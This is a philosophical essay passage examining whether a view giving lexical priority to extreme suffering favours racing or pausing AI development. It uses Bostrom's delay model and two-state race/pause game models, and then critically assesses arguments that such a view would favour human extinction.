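Bostrom makes the most detailed case that delay harms people alive today, comparing humanity to a patient with severe heart disease who is considering a dangerous operation. In Bostrom's simplest model, people have 40 years left on average without superintelligence and 1,400 with it. Launching it immediately then raises life expectancy if the chance x that it kills everyone satisfies

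(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40,

which means any x below about 97%. More realistic versions allow AI to become safer over time, and often recommend waiting a few months or years.

The part of Bostrom's argument closest to a threshold view is about priority for the worst off. Sick, poor and miserable people have less to lose from a risky launch and more to gain, and many can't wait for a later one. Bostrom concludes that giving their interests extra weight favours an earlier launch.

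This is a good reason to take r seriously, but the calculation can't settle whether to race or pause on a threshold view. The main benefit it counts is longer and happier life, which is ordinary welfare, and the catastrophe it counts is death. No outcome in the model leaves anyone in a state worse than death. Bostrom deliberately leaves future generations and digital minds for later work, so the worst-off people in the model are today's patients, who may be much better off than the victims of an s-risk. Carlsmith also calls ignoring future people in this context a glaring moral omission.

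Michael Dickens, who writes about AI and animal welfare, reaches the opposite conclusion in *We won't solve post-alignment problems by doing research* (2025). He considers dangers that would remain even if AI did what its developers wanted, including cruel rulers, mistreated digital minds and threats to torture simulated people. Companies are at least trying to keep AI under control, but he thinks they mostly ignore these problems. He argues that philosophers have made little progress on comparable questions in 300 years, so researchers probably won't answer the post-alignment ones in the next ten. He therefore considers a pause the best option.

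Dickens also raises the best reply, which is that most people don't care about the welfare of AI systems or wild animals, and a pause might not change that. A superintelligence that shared human values might even handle these problems better than people would. This is a serious difficulty on a threshold view, since a pause that keeps people in control has little value if they keep neglecting the same victims. But the slow progress of philosophy is also a reason not to create billions of digital minds before anyone knows whether they can suffer.

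Dickens (2026) later made a stronger claim in *Sentient Welfare Across Three Futures*, arguing that if superintelligence is coming soon and nobody is on course to align it, other work for animals and digital minds won't pay off. Dickens concludes that the first step is then to stop it from destroying everything of value, whether by campaigning for a pause, regulating AI companies or doing alignment research. James Faville objected in a comment that research on decision theory could still make an uncontrolled AI less harmful. On a threshold view, Faville has the better argument, because an AI that kills everyone and creates no further suffering is far less bad than one that also tortures.

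Critics of pausing worry that it would let more countries and companies catch up, which could lead to more conflict between AI systems of similar strength. Supporters of a global moratorium answer that a real one would stop frontier research everywhere and end only when countries agreed to resume. That would limit rivals' progress on software, but they could still build power plants and data centres. A country could also leave the agreement. Carlsmith doubts that a ban could last for decades, because governments change and research on algorithms is hard to police.

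Vinding thinks it is "highly uncertain" whether any realistic pause would be beneficial, and considers most pause advocates overconfident. Vinding doesn't oppose campaigning for a pause, but expects more good to come from research on worst-case AI safety or from persuading more people to take s-risks seriously.

Vinding's advice is about how to spend scarce time and money. A campaigner has to choose between working for a pause and studying near misses, but a government could pause AI and fund the research too. Someone could therefore agree with Vinding about where to donate and still vote for a pause. Vinding's doubt about whether a pause would help is a bigger problem for supporters of a pause, because it applies to governments too.

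### Four policies instead of two

When one country or company pauses alone, both sides of the break-even test are small. Others keep working, so advanced AI arrives only slightly later and present suffering lasts barely longer. The pause mainly affects who builds it. Carlsmith distinguishes between using up a lead, where a developer slows down without falling behind, and dropping out of the race. If a Chinese company would catch up with the United States in about six months, as one estimate suggests, a longer American pause would mean dropping out. MIRI suggests that the United States could use a domestic pause as leverage for a global one, in which case most of the domestic pause's value would depend on the negotiations.

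An agreed pause has much larger effects. According to Semafor, the recent *AI 2040: Plan A* proposes that the United States and China halt frontier research for a couple of years while they build safeguards. On a threshold view, the most important danger may come from the system that enforces the pause. Carlsmith worries that international limits would concentrate power, and Bostrom worries that a strong control apparatus could push the future towards totalitarianism. An inspectorate able to find every hidden data centre might also help a future tyrant track down dissidents.

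A slower pace would cause less delay than a full pause. Carlsmith prefers safety checks at each new level of capability to one long halt after which the race resumes unchanged. Bostrom often favours moving quickly until AI with general human-level abilities is ready, then waiting before releasing it widely, because researchers learn most about a system once they can study it. But by then AI may already be doing AI research, which could make it hard to stop in time.

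The last option is to race but add safeguards against suffering, such as a harmless backup goal for an AI whose main goal fails. The Center on Long-Term Risk thinks that avoiding the worst outcomes may be easier than fully solving the problem of control. If safeguards reduced later suffering under racing from 40 units to 35 without taking extra time, racing would be better than the ten-year pause, which totals 38 units when r is 0.4. But the same safeguards would also help after a pause. If they reduced later suffering in that case from 30 units to 26, the pause's total would fall to 34, just below racing's 35. Developers in a close race also have the most reason to skip the safeguards.

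### A model of two states deciding whether to pause

An agreed pause depends on what each side expects the other to do. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) models two states that each choose to race or pause. Pausing means taking every precaution, so if both pause, one of them still eventually wins safely. A state that races is faster, but if it wins, it has a 15% chance, based on surveys of experts, of losing control of its AI, which is a catastrophe for both states.

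A safe win is worth 1, a safe loss 1 − W and a catastrophe −C. W is the winner's advantage, so if W is 1 the loser gets nothing. Write s for the chance that a state's AI stays under control if that state wins, which is 1 for a state that pauses and 0.85 for one that races. The expected payoff for state i against state j is

P(i wins) · [s_i − (1 − s_i)C] + P(i loses) · [s_j(1 − W) − (1 − s_j)C].

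The chance of winning depends on how far ahead a state is and how uncertain the technology is. When W is 1 and uncertainty is low (σ = 0.1 in the model), two equally capable states each win half the time if they make the same choice, but a state that races against a paused rival wins about 82% of the time. The first state's payoffs are then as follows.

| | Rival pauses | Rival races |
| --- | --- | --- |
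| Pause | 0.500 | 0.182 − 0.123C |
| Race | 0.695 − 0.123C | 0.425 − 0.150C |

Whatever its rival does, each state does better by racing if C is below about 1.6 and by pausing if C is above about 8.9. Between those values, each does better by doing what it expects its rival to do, so the result depends on trust. Carlsmith thinks the real situation may be like this, and warns that assuming the other side will cheat can lead it to cheat. If one state is far enough ahead, a fourth outcome is possible, in which the leader pauses and the one behind races to overtake it.

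Roussel and colleagues treat catastrophe as finitely bad. The lexical version below extends their model and is not one of their results. If a catastrophe is worse than any number of lost races, each state minimises the chance of catastrophe and considers winning only to break ties.

| | Rival pauses | Rival races |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Pause | 0% | 12.3% |
| Race | 12.3% | 15% |

Pausing is now better whatever the rival does. This holds however far ahead either state is, because a state that pauses always keeps some chance of winning safely. Neither state needs to trust the other, and the prize for winning no longer affects the choice.

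This argument that a threshold view favours pausing assumes that extreme suffering follows only from loss of control. A rival's victory could also lead to torture or to vast numbers of mistreated digital minds. Suppose that a rival's safe victory would lead to V units of extreme suffering, uncontrolled AI to U units and the state's own victory to none. If the rival pauses, the expected suffering is 0.5V units if the state pauses and 0.123U + 0.182V if it races. Pausing is then better only if U is more than about 2.6 times V. If the rival races, U must be more than about 9.9 times V.

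Giving extreme suffering lexical priority removes wealth and prestige from the calculation, but a government that expected agony under its rival's rule would still have reason to fear losing, and so could hold a threshold view and still race. If the two governments would treat everyone equally badly, it wouldn't matter which won, and pausing would be better as long as uncontrolled AI would cause a greater amount of extreme suffering than human-controlled AI. Tomasik puts the chance that uncontrolled AI would cause more suffering at only 52%, though his estimate is for suffering in general.

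*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (Tan, 2026) is more pessimistic. It models a race that is already underway, in which each side decides when to release its AI. A catastrophe harms both sides equally whoever causes it, so the harm appears in the payoffs for both leading and following and cancels out. Making the catastrophe worse therefore doesn't deter anyone.

In a lexical version of Tan's model, each side would face the same expected extreme suffering whether it led or followed, so the prize would break the tie in favour of racing. But if one side's restraint made a catastrophe even slightly less likely, there would be no tie and that side should hold back. The models of Tan and of Roussel and colleagues lead to opposite advice because they differ on whether one side's restraint changes the total risk. A leading laboratory's restraint probably does. Restraint by a company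 far behind the leaders may change the risk only a tiny amount, though under the standard rule even a tiny reduction is enough to favour holding back.

Both models leave out a good deal. Roussel and colleagues note that theirs has only two players, who each choose once and cannot continue more slowly with better safety, among other limits. Real governments don't minimise extreme suffering, so the lexical version describes what a government with a threshold view should do, not what the US or China will do.

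### Pausing in order to learn

If nobody knows whether racing would increase extreme suffering, a pause might still be useful because people could end it after learning more. Suppose racing is equally likely to cause 20 more or 20 fewer units of extreme suffering than a long halt, so the two choices are equal on average. A two-year pause would add 1.6 units of present suffering if r is 0.4. If researchers found out during the pause which case was true, people could choose correctly, and expected extreme suffering would be 10 units lower than if they committed to either choice now. The pause is therefore worthwhile if the chance of finding out is above 16%.

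Racing offers less chance to correct a mistake if it leads to institutions that nobody can change. In the EA Forum's *Existential Choices Symposium*, one participant thought such a lock-in quite a bit more likely than extinction this century, but another thought extinction at least as likely.

A real pause may not be fully reversible either. Bostrom gives several examples:

- A brief moratorium could turn into a permanent ban.
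- Chips could keep improving while AI development stood still, so progress after the pause might be sudden and more dangerous.
- A pause that came too early could make people unwilling to have another when they needed it.

If the pause in the example let rivals catch up and so added 2 units of later suffering, the chance of learning the answer would have to be above 36%.

Two years probably wouldn't be enough to learn whether human control reduces extreme suffering. Researchers might make more progress on narrower questions, such as how to stop an AI from carrying out threats or whether a backup goal works. They could study these best by experimenting on capable systems, which favours pausing later. Bostrom observes that safety tests are useful only if the people in charge are willing to act on them. A government that will resume on a fixed date whatever researchers find therefore gains little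 from waiting.

Carlsmith recommends making a pause possible before deciding whether to have one. Governments could develop tools to inspect data centres and verify an agreement, then use them only if the evidence supported a pause. This keeps both options open and delays almost nothing, so it's easier to defend under uncertainty than starting a long pause now. The main drawback is that the enforcement tools would exist even if nobody agreed to a pause, and a cruel government could use them.

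A threshold view gives very little guidance on the choice between racing and pausing to someone who has no idea which policy leads to more extreme suffering and no prospect of finding out. The standard rule requires a best estimate, and an estimate that favours one side by a billionth of a unit would decide the choice, even though such a slight difference is hardly better than a guess. The alternative is Vinding's suggestion to let milder effects decide when the effect on extreme suffering is completely unclear. Wealth and longer lives would then count in favour of racing, and the risk of human extinction against it, much as they do for a classical utilitarian.

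## Whether a threshold view favours extinction

A world that is certain to stay empty has zero expected extreme suffering. Any future in which people or animals live on for long has some chance of extreme suffering, so its expected amount is above zero. The standard rule therefore ranks the empty world higher, however happy the other would be. Critics conclude that anyone who holds a threshold view should prefer extinction to both racing and pausing.

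### From Smart's ruler to Crisp's asteroid

The argument predates Smart's 1958 note. In *The World Destruction Argument*, Knutsson (2017) traces it to Ingemar Hedenius, who raised it in Swedish in 1955 as a problem for his own view that goods can't counterbalance some evils. That view was closer to a threshold view than the one Smart attacked.

Smart's ruler has a weapon that would instantly kill the whole human race, sparing everyone the suffering, however slight, that they would otherwise have before dying. A likely reply is that using it seems to violate two further principles that Popper had added, roughly that people should tolerate the tolerant and resist tyranny. Smart answers in *Negative Utilitarianism* that people resist even kindly tyrants because tyranny leads to misery in the long run, which could not happen if everyone were dead.

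To use this argument against a threshold view, a critic has to change one premise. Such a view allows happiness to make up for a toothache, so the critic must claim instead that someone, at some time, might suffer beyond the threshold, which hardly anyone would deny. Alexander argues in *Against Lexical Suffering Focused Utilitarianism* that extinction is preferable because there will always be such a chance and nothing good could be worth it. Mogensen says this apparent support for extinction is the greatest drawback of accepting a threshold view.

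Setting the threshold so high that perhaps no life will ever cross it doesn't avoid the problem. Under the standard rule, a one-in-a-trillion chance of one such life still outranks all the happiness in the world, so a defender of the threshold view would also need a satisfactory way to ignore tiny probabilities.

The philosopher Roger Crisp imagines a huge asteroid that will end any possibility of life on Earth unless someone with the power to deflect it does so. BioEdge (2025) quotes him as saying that it isn't unreasonable to think that no amount of good can counterbalance an hour of torture. If that's right, the best outcome might be to let the asteroid hit. Crisp claims only that extinction might be good and that people should think about it more.

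The objection combines three claims that need separate answers:

- An empty world would be better than any future we can realistically expect.
- Anyone able to bring about an empty world ought to do so.
- If AI caused human extinction, the result would be an empty world.

### What human extinction would leave behind

The claim about AI is the easiest to reject, because humans aren't the only beings that can suffer. Mogensen (2023) similarly points out in *Philosophical Considerations Relevant to Valuing Continued Human Survival* that Smart's original argument isn't strictly valid, since a weapon that kills only humans might not minimise suffering overall. The table shows who might be left to suffer after different kinds of extinction.

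| Event | Farmed animals | Wild animals | AI systems that may suffer |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A pandemic kills all humans | few or none | probably more than now | few or none |
| Uncontrolled AI kills all humans but ignores nature | few or none | probably more than now | possibly vast numbers |
| Uncontrolled AI uses up the whole planet | none | none | possibly vast numbers |
| All sentient life on Earth ends | none | none, unless they evolve again | none |

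Factory farming would probably end in every case. In an interview with 80,000 Hours, Mogensen says that AI systems wouldn't need to eat animals, though systems with strange goals probably wouldn't care how wild animals fare. Knutsson adds that without humans, wild animals would have more room, and nobody would be left who might one day relieve their suffering.

The larger worry is the AI itself. Knutsson argues that extinction through AI is more likely than other kinds of extinction to replace humans with a vastly larger number of sentient beings, because the AI might spread into space. Mogensen points out that AI systems could have much greater capacities for both suffering and happiness than humans have.

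Extinction could therefore be worse in expectation even if it would probably leave nobody to suffer. Suppose human survival would lead to 30 expected units of extreme suffering, while an AI that killed everyone would create 1,000 units if its machines could suffer and none if they couldn't. Even with a 95% chance that the machines couldn't suffer, extinction would lead to 50 expected units, more than survival would. Extinction would be better only if the chance that the machines could suffer were below 3%.

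With other numbers, a threshold view would favour extinction. Tomasik is nearly undecided about whether uncontrolled AI would cause more suffering than people would, while Stafforini thinks it very probably wouldn't. Someone who agreed with Stafforini and held a threshold view would have a reason to fear loss of control less than most people do. But that reason depends on a guess about whether machines can suffer, and doesn't follow from human extinction alone.

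Even if all life on Earth ended, sentient animals could evolve again, and so could a species able to settle space. Vinding's *Comments on Mogensen's "The weight of suffering"* (Center for Reducing Suffering) therefore distinguishes temporary from permanent extinction. If people would otherwise have abolished suffering, temporary extinction followed by hundreds of millions of years of animals suffering in the wild could be far worse than survival. On the other side, Knutsson also argues that extinct humans can't spread suffering through space, and that their successors might not evolve before Earth became uninhabitable.

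### Killing everyone in order to replace them

None of this would matter if Smart's weapon ended all sentient life permanently. Many philosophers treat the case as a reason to prefer classical utilitarianism, but Knutsson replies that classical utilitarians face a parallel case. Dale Jamieson noted in 1984 that they apparently can't object to painlessly killing everyone now alive if equally happy people who would not otherwise have lived take their place. Knutsson credits David Pearce with a harder version, in which the world is already a paradise without suffering. Classical utilitarianism implies that it would be right to kill everyone in it and replace them with beings whose total well-being is slightly higher.

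An important parallel is that only the amount of welfare matters in both theories, so neither gives a person any claim of their own against being killed. But Smart's ruler leaves nothing behind, while the killer in Pearce's case leaves a happier world. In arguing for replacing humanity, though not for killing it, the classical utilitarian Torbjörn Tännsjö imagined a night sky in which every light is a blissful robot.

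Knutsson nevertheless finds killing to create happiness more objectionable than killing to prevent suffering. People accept some killing of the second kind, such as putting down an animal in agony or shooting someone about to commit murder. These examples offer little support, because the one killed is either in pain or causing the danger, while Smart's ruler would kill billions of people who are neither, many of them happy.

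The two theories also differ in how much it takes for them to recommend killing everyone. If no happier replacements were available, a classical utilitarian would preserve a future with a trillion joyful lives and one life of torture. On a threshold view, that future is worse than an empty world. Knutsson doubts that anyone can say which theory recommends killing everyone in more possible situations, because there's no agreed way to count situations. That's fair, but a future with some torture in it looks a good deal more like ours than a suffering-free paradise does.

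Knutsson's reply also works less well for a threshold view than for the theory Knutsson has in mind, on which only suffering counts. That theory gives no reason to replace the inhabitants of a painless paradise with happier ones. A threshold view does, because when extreme suffering is zero in both worlds, ordinary welfare decides the ranking, so (0, 1,001) ranks above (0, 1,000). Someone who always brings about the higher-ranked world would therefore end a world that contains torture, and would kill and replace everyone in a world that doesn't.

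So the parallel may stop classical utilitarians from using mass killing as a reason to prefer their own theory, but it is no defence against a critic who rejects both theories because both permit mass killing.

### Bergman's reasons against acting

Bergman uses a different example to argue that preferring annihilation isn't absurd. If the only alternative were a thousand people tortured forever, with no happiness anywhere, nearly everyone would choose a painless end to all sentience. But classical utilitarians would choose it too, because there is no happiness to weigh against the suffering. The example therefore doesn't test what is distinctive about a threshold view.

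Bergman then gives four reasons why someone who holds such a view shouldn't try to destroy the world. Each is a reason for restraint in practice, but it answers the objection in principle only if it would still apply to a version of Smart's weapon that was certain to end all sentient life everywhere, painlessly and for good.

Bergman isn't certain that the threshold view is true and may be overlooking duties that forbid mass killing. Both points still apply to someone who has the perfect weapon. But if people weigh theories by expected value, moral uncertainty increases the danger, because even those who mostly reject the view would have reason to act on it.

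Most people want humanity to survive, and those who want to reduce suffering will achieve more by compromising with them than by threatening what they value. But if someone used the perfect weapon, nobody would be left to retaliate or withdraw their trust. Smart makes a similar point about tyranny. Knutsson describes an argument for cooperation that might apply even then. In a very large universe, one person's decision to destroy a world is evidence that similar agents elsewhere, with other values, will also do things that this person considers terrible. That argument relies on a disputed kind of decision theory, and classical utilitarians can use it equally well.

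Bergman thinks that ending suffering through extinction is practically impossible, and that critics greatly underrate this point. If most people stopped having children, a community of a thousand who kept having them could repopulate the Earth. Killing all humans would leave the animals, killing the animals too would allow life to evolve again, and destroying the planet would do nothing about aliens. Bergman admits that this is suspiciously convenient, but it does seem to be true.

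This is a weaker reason for restraint than Bergman suggests, because the standard rule doesn't require anyone to end all suffering. If human extinction would cut expected extreme suffering from 100 units to 99, the rule would favour extinction even though 99 units would remain. A better practical reason for restraint is that nobody knows whether extinction would reduce or increase the total. Bergman concedes that the view might recommend destruction if we did know. The example is someone who triggers vacuum collapse, a hypothetical event that would destroy the universe, when quite sure that it would reduce extreme suffering.

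**Irreversible acts by one party.** Suppose ten people could each end the world alone, and that doing so would in fact make things worse. Each has an independent 10% chance of wrongly concluding that it would make things better. The chance that at least one of them acts is

1 − 0.9¹⁰ ≈ 65%,

even though each is probably right. Bergman therefore wants a robust consensus among careful people, or some way to stop anyone from acting alone, before anybody does something so final. This is an excellent reason not to trust one's own judgement about ending the world. But it's about the risk of error, and the perfect weapon leaves no room for error about the results.

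Three of these reasons are therefore mainly practical. Moral uncertainty goes further, but only with a suitable method for handling it.

### Limits on killing

A more principled answer is that it isn't always permissible to bring about the best outcome. Mogensen notes that we may have strong reasons to conserve humanity that don't depend on how good the future will be. Someone could think an empty world would be better and still hold that killing innocent people against their will is wrong. This answer applies even to the perfect weapon. Smart's remark about the long run doesn't rebut it, because on this view the wrongness of killing doesn't depend on later misery.

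However, the limit has to be very strict. Many people who believe in such limits make exceptions when enough is at stake, for example if killing one person would save a million. Anyone who ranks preventing one tortured life above all the world's happiness will think enough is nearly always at stake. To guard against every version of Smart's case, a defender probably needs an absolute ban.

Replying to Mogensen, Vinding suggests counting killings and rights violations as bad in themselves, perhaps as bad as the worst lives. This fits Mogensen's definition, which requires only that good lives can't offset tortured ones. The (S, H) model could include it by adding killings to S. But if the aim is still to minimise the total, killing eight billion people now might prevent more killings later. At half a million murders a year, a future of 16,000 years would contain eight billion murders, in addition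 to its torture. Vinding therefore pairs the suggestion with optimism about people's ability to prevent suffering and other evils. Without that optimism, a ban on killing protects people better than adding killings to the total does.

In *Ethical analysis of purported risks and disasters involving suffering, extinction*, Knutsson (2025) argues that it is especially wrong to expose people to a risk of extreme suffering without their consent for someone else's pure benefit, meaning a benefit that doesn't reduce anything bad. For example, we may drive a little less carefully to get an injured stranger to hospital, but not to make someone else's pleasure more intense. Smart's ruler would act without anyone's consent, but to prevent harm and not for a pure benefit. Knutsson also applies the idea to people who want to save humanity, arguing that measures against extinction should generally reduce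 the risk of severe suffering on a large scale, or at least not increase it.

A ban on killing doesn't require anyone to stop Crisp's asteroid, because letting it hit isn't killing in the usual sense. The defender therefore also needs a duty to rescue, and it must be strong enough to hold even if rescue leads to torture in later centuries. The ban also doesn't settle how much effort people must put into survival. Knutsson (2022) treats that as a separate question and argues that many moderate choices affecting the chance of extinction are permissible, including choices about how to set priorities.

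### Häyry's second basic need

Extinction needn't involve killing if everyone freely decides not to have children. Häyry (2023), in *Exit Duty Generator*, makes the difference between killing and voluntary childlessness central to a revised negative utilitarianism. The theory gives no weight to happiness and recognises two basic needs, to avoid suffering and to direct one's own life. It holds that frustrating the second is as bad as frustrating the first, even if it causes no pain.

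To find out whether anyone has a duty, Häyry works through a series of questions:

1. Does the situation frustrate somebody's basic needs?
2. Can that individual or group make its own choices, and does it accept the frustration? If it accepts, nobody has a duty to intervene.
3. If it doesn't accept, can it solve the problem itself? If not, others have a provisional duty to help.
4. Would helping frustrate the basic needs of others? If so, the theory gives no final verdict, and people have to settle the case by a wider ethical inquiry.

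The last step replaces the usual adding up of suffering. Häyry applies the procedure to a Big Red Button that would make humanity vanish instantly. If only suffering counts, anyone who can press the button has a duty to do so. On Häyry's theory nobody has this duty, because humanity has chosen to continue despite the suffering. The theory allows people who disagree to end their own lives but not anyone else's. Häyry tentatively treats animals' drive to survive as another form of self-direction, so humans shouldn't wipe them out either. Häyry thinks it would be rational to let the human species die out if every human agreed, though still not a moral duty.

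The weak step is the claim that humanity accepts its own suffering. Torture victims may not accept theirs, and people who don't yet exist can't. Häyry recognises this problem in parenthood, where a couple's wish for a child conflicts with the needs of the child, who will suffer without having agreed to it. The couple therefore has a strong provisional duty not to reproduce, and the case goes to the wider inquiry. The button involves the same conflict on a much larger scale, so it should go there too. The inquiry would presumably forbid pressing it, but mainly because of the ordinary objections to killing.

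Someone with a threshold view could include Häyry's second need by counting severe violations of people's choices as part of S. But as with murders, enough future victims would outweigh the eight billion people whose wishes the button would override. Häyry avoids this only by refusing to add up the two sides, which means giving up a complete ranking of outcomes.

### An asteroid nobody could have stopped

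Suppose a defender of a threshold view accepts an absolute ban on killing and a strong duty to rescue. An asteroid nobody noticed then painlessly and permanently ends all sentient life, and no life exists elsewhere. Without the asteroid, there would have been a billion years of joy and one person tortured for an hour. Nobody has done anything wrong or failed in any duty, so neither principle is relevant. If an hour of torture crosses the threshold, the view still implies that extinction was better than the future it prevented.

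Vinding questions the intuition that the end of humanity would be terrible. Evolution may have given people what Thomas Metzinger calls an existence bias, a tendency to favour survival almost no matter what. People may also be confusing the end of humanity with the violence they usually associate with it. Removing the violence makes the case less disturbing. The appeal to evolution is riskier for a defender of the threshold view, because evolution may also explain why agony seems more important than any joy.

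In the 80,000 Hours interview, Mogensen says arguments like these should make people less certain that extinction would be very bad, but still suspects it would be. A defender of the threshold view can share Mogensen's opposition to causing extinction and work to prevent it out of duty to the people now alive. But if extinction came painlessly and through nobody's fault, the defender would have to accept that avoiding one hour of torture outweighs the loss of a billion joyful years.
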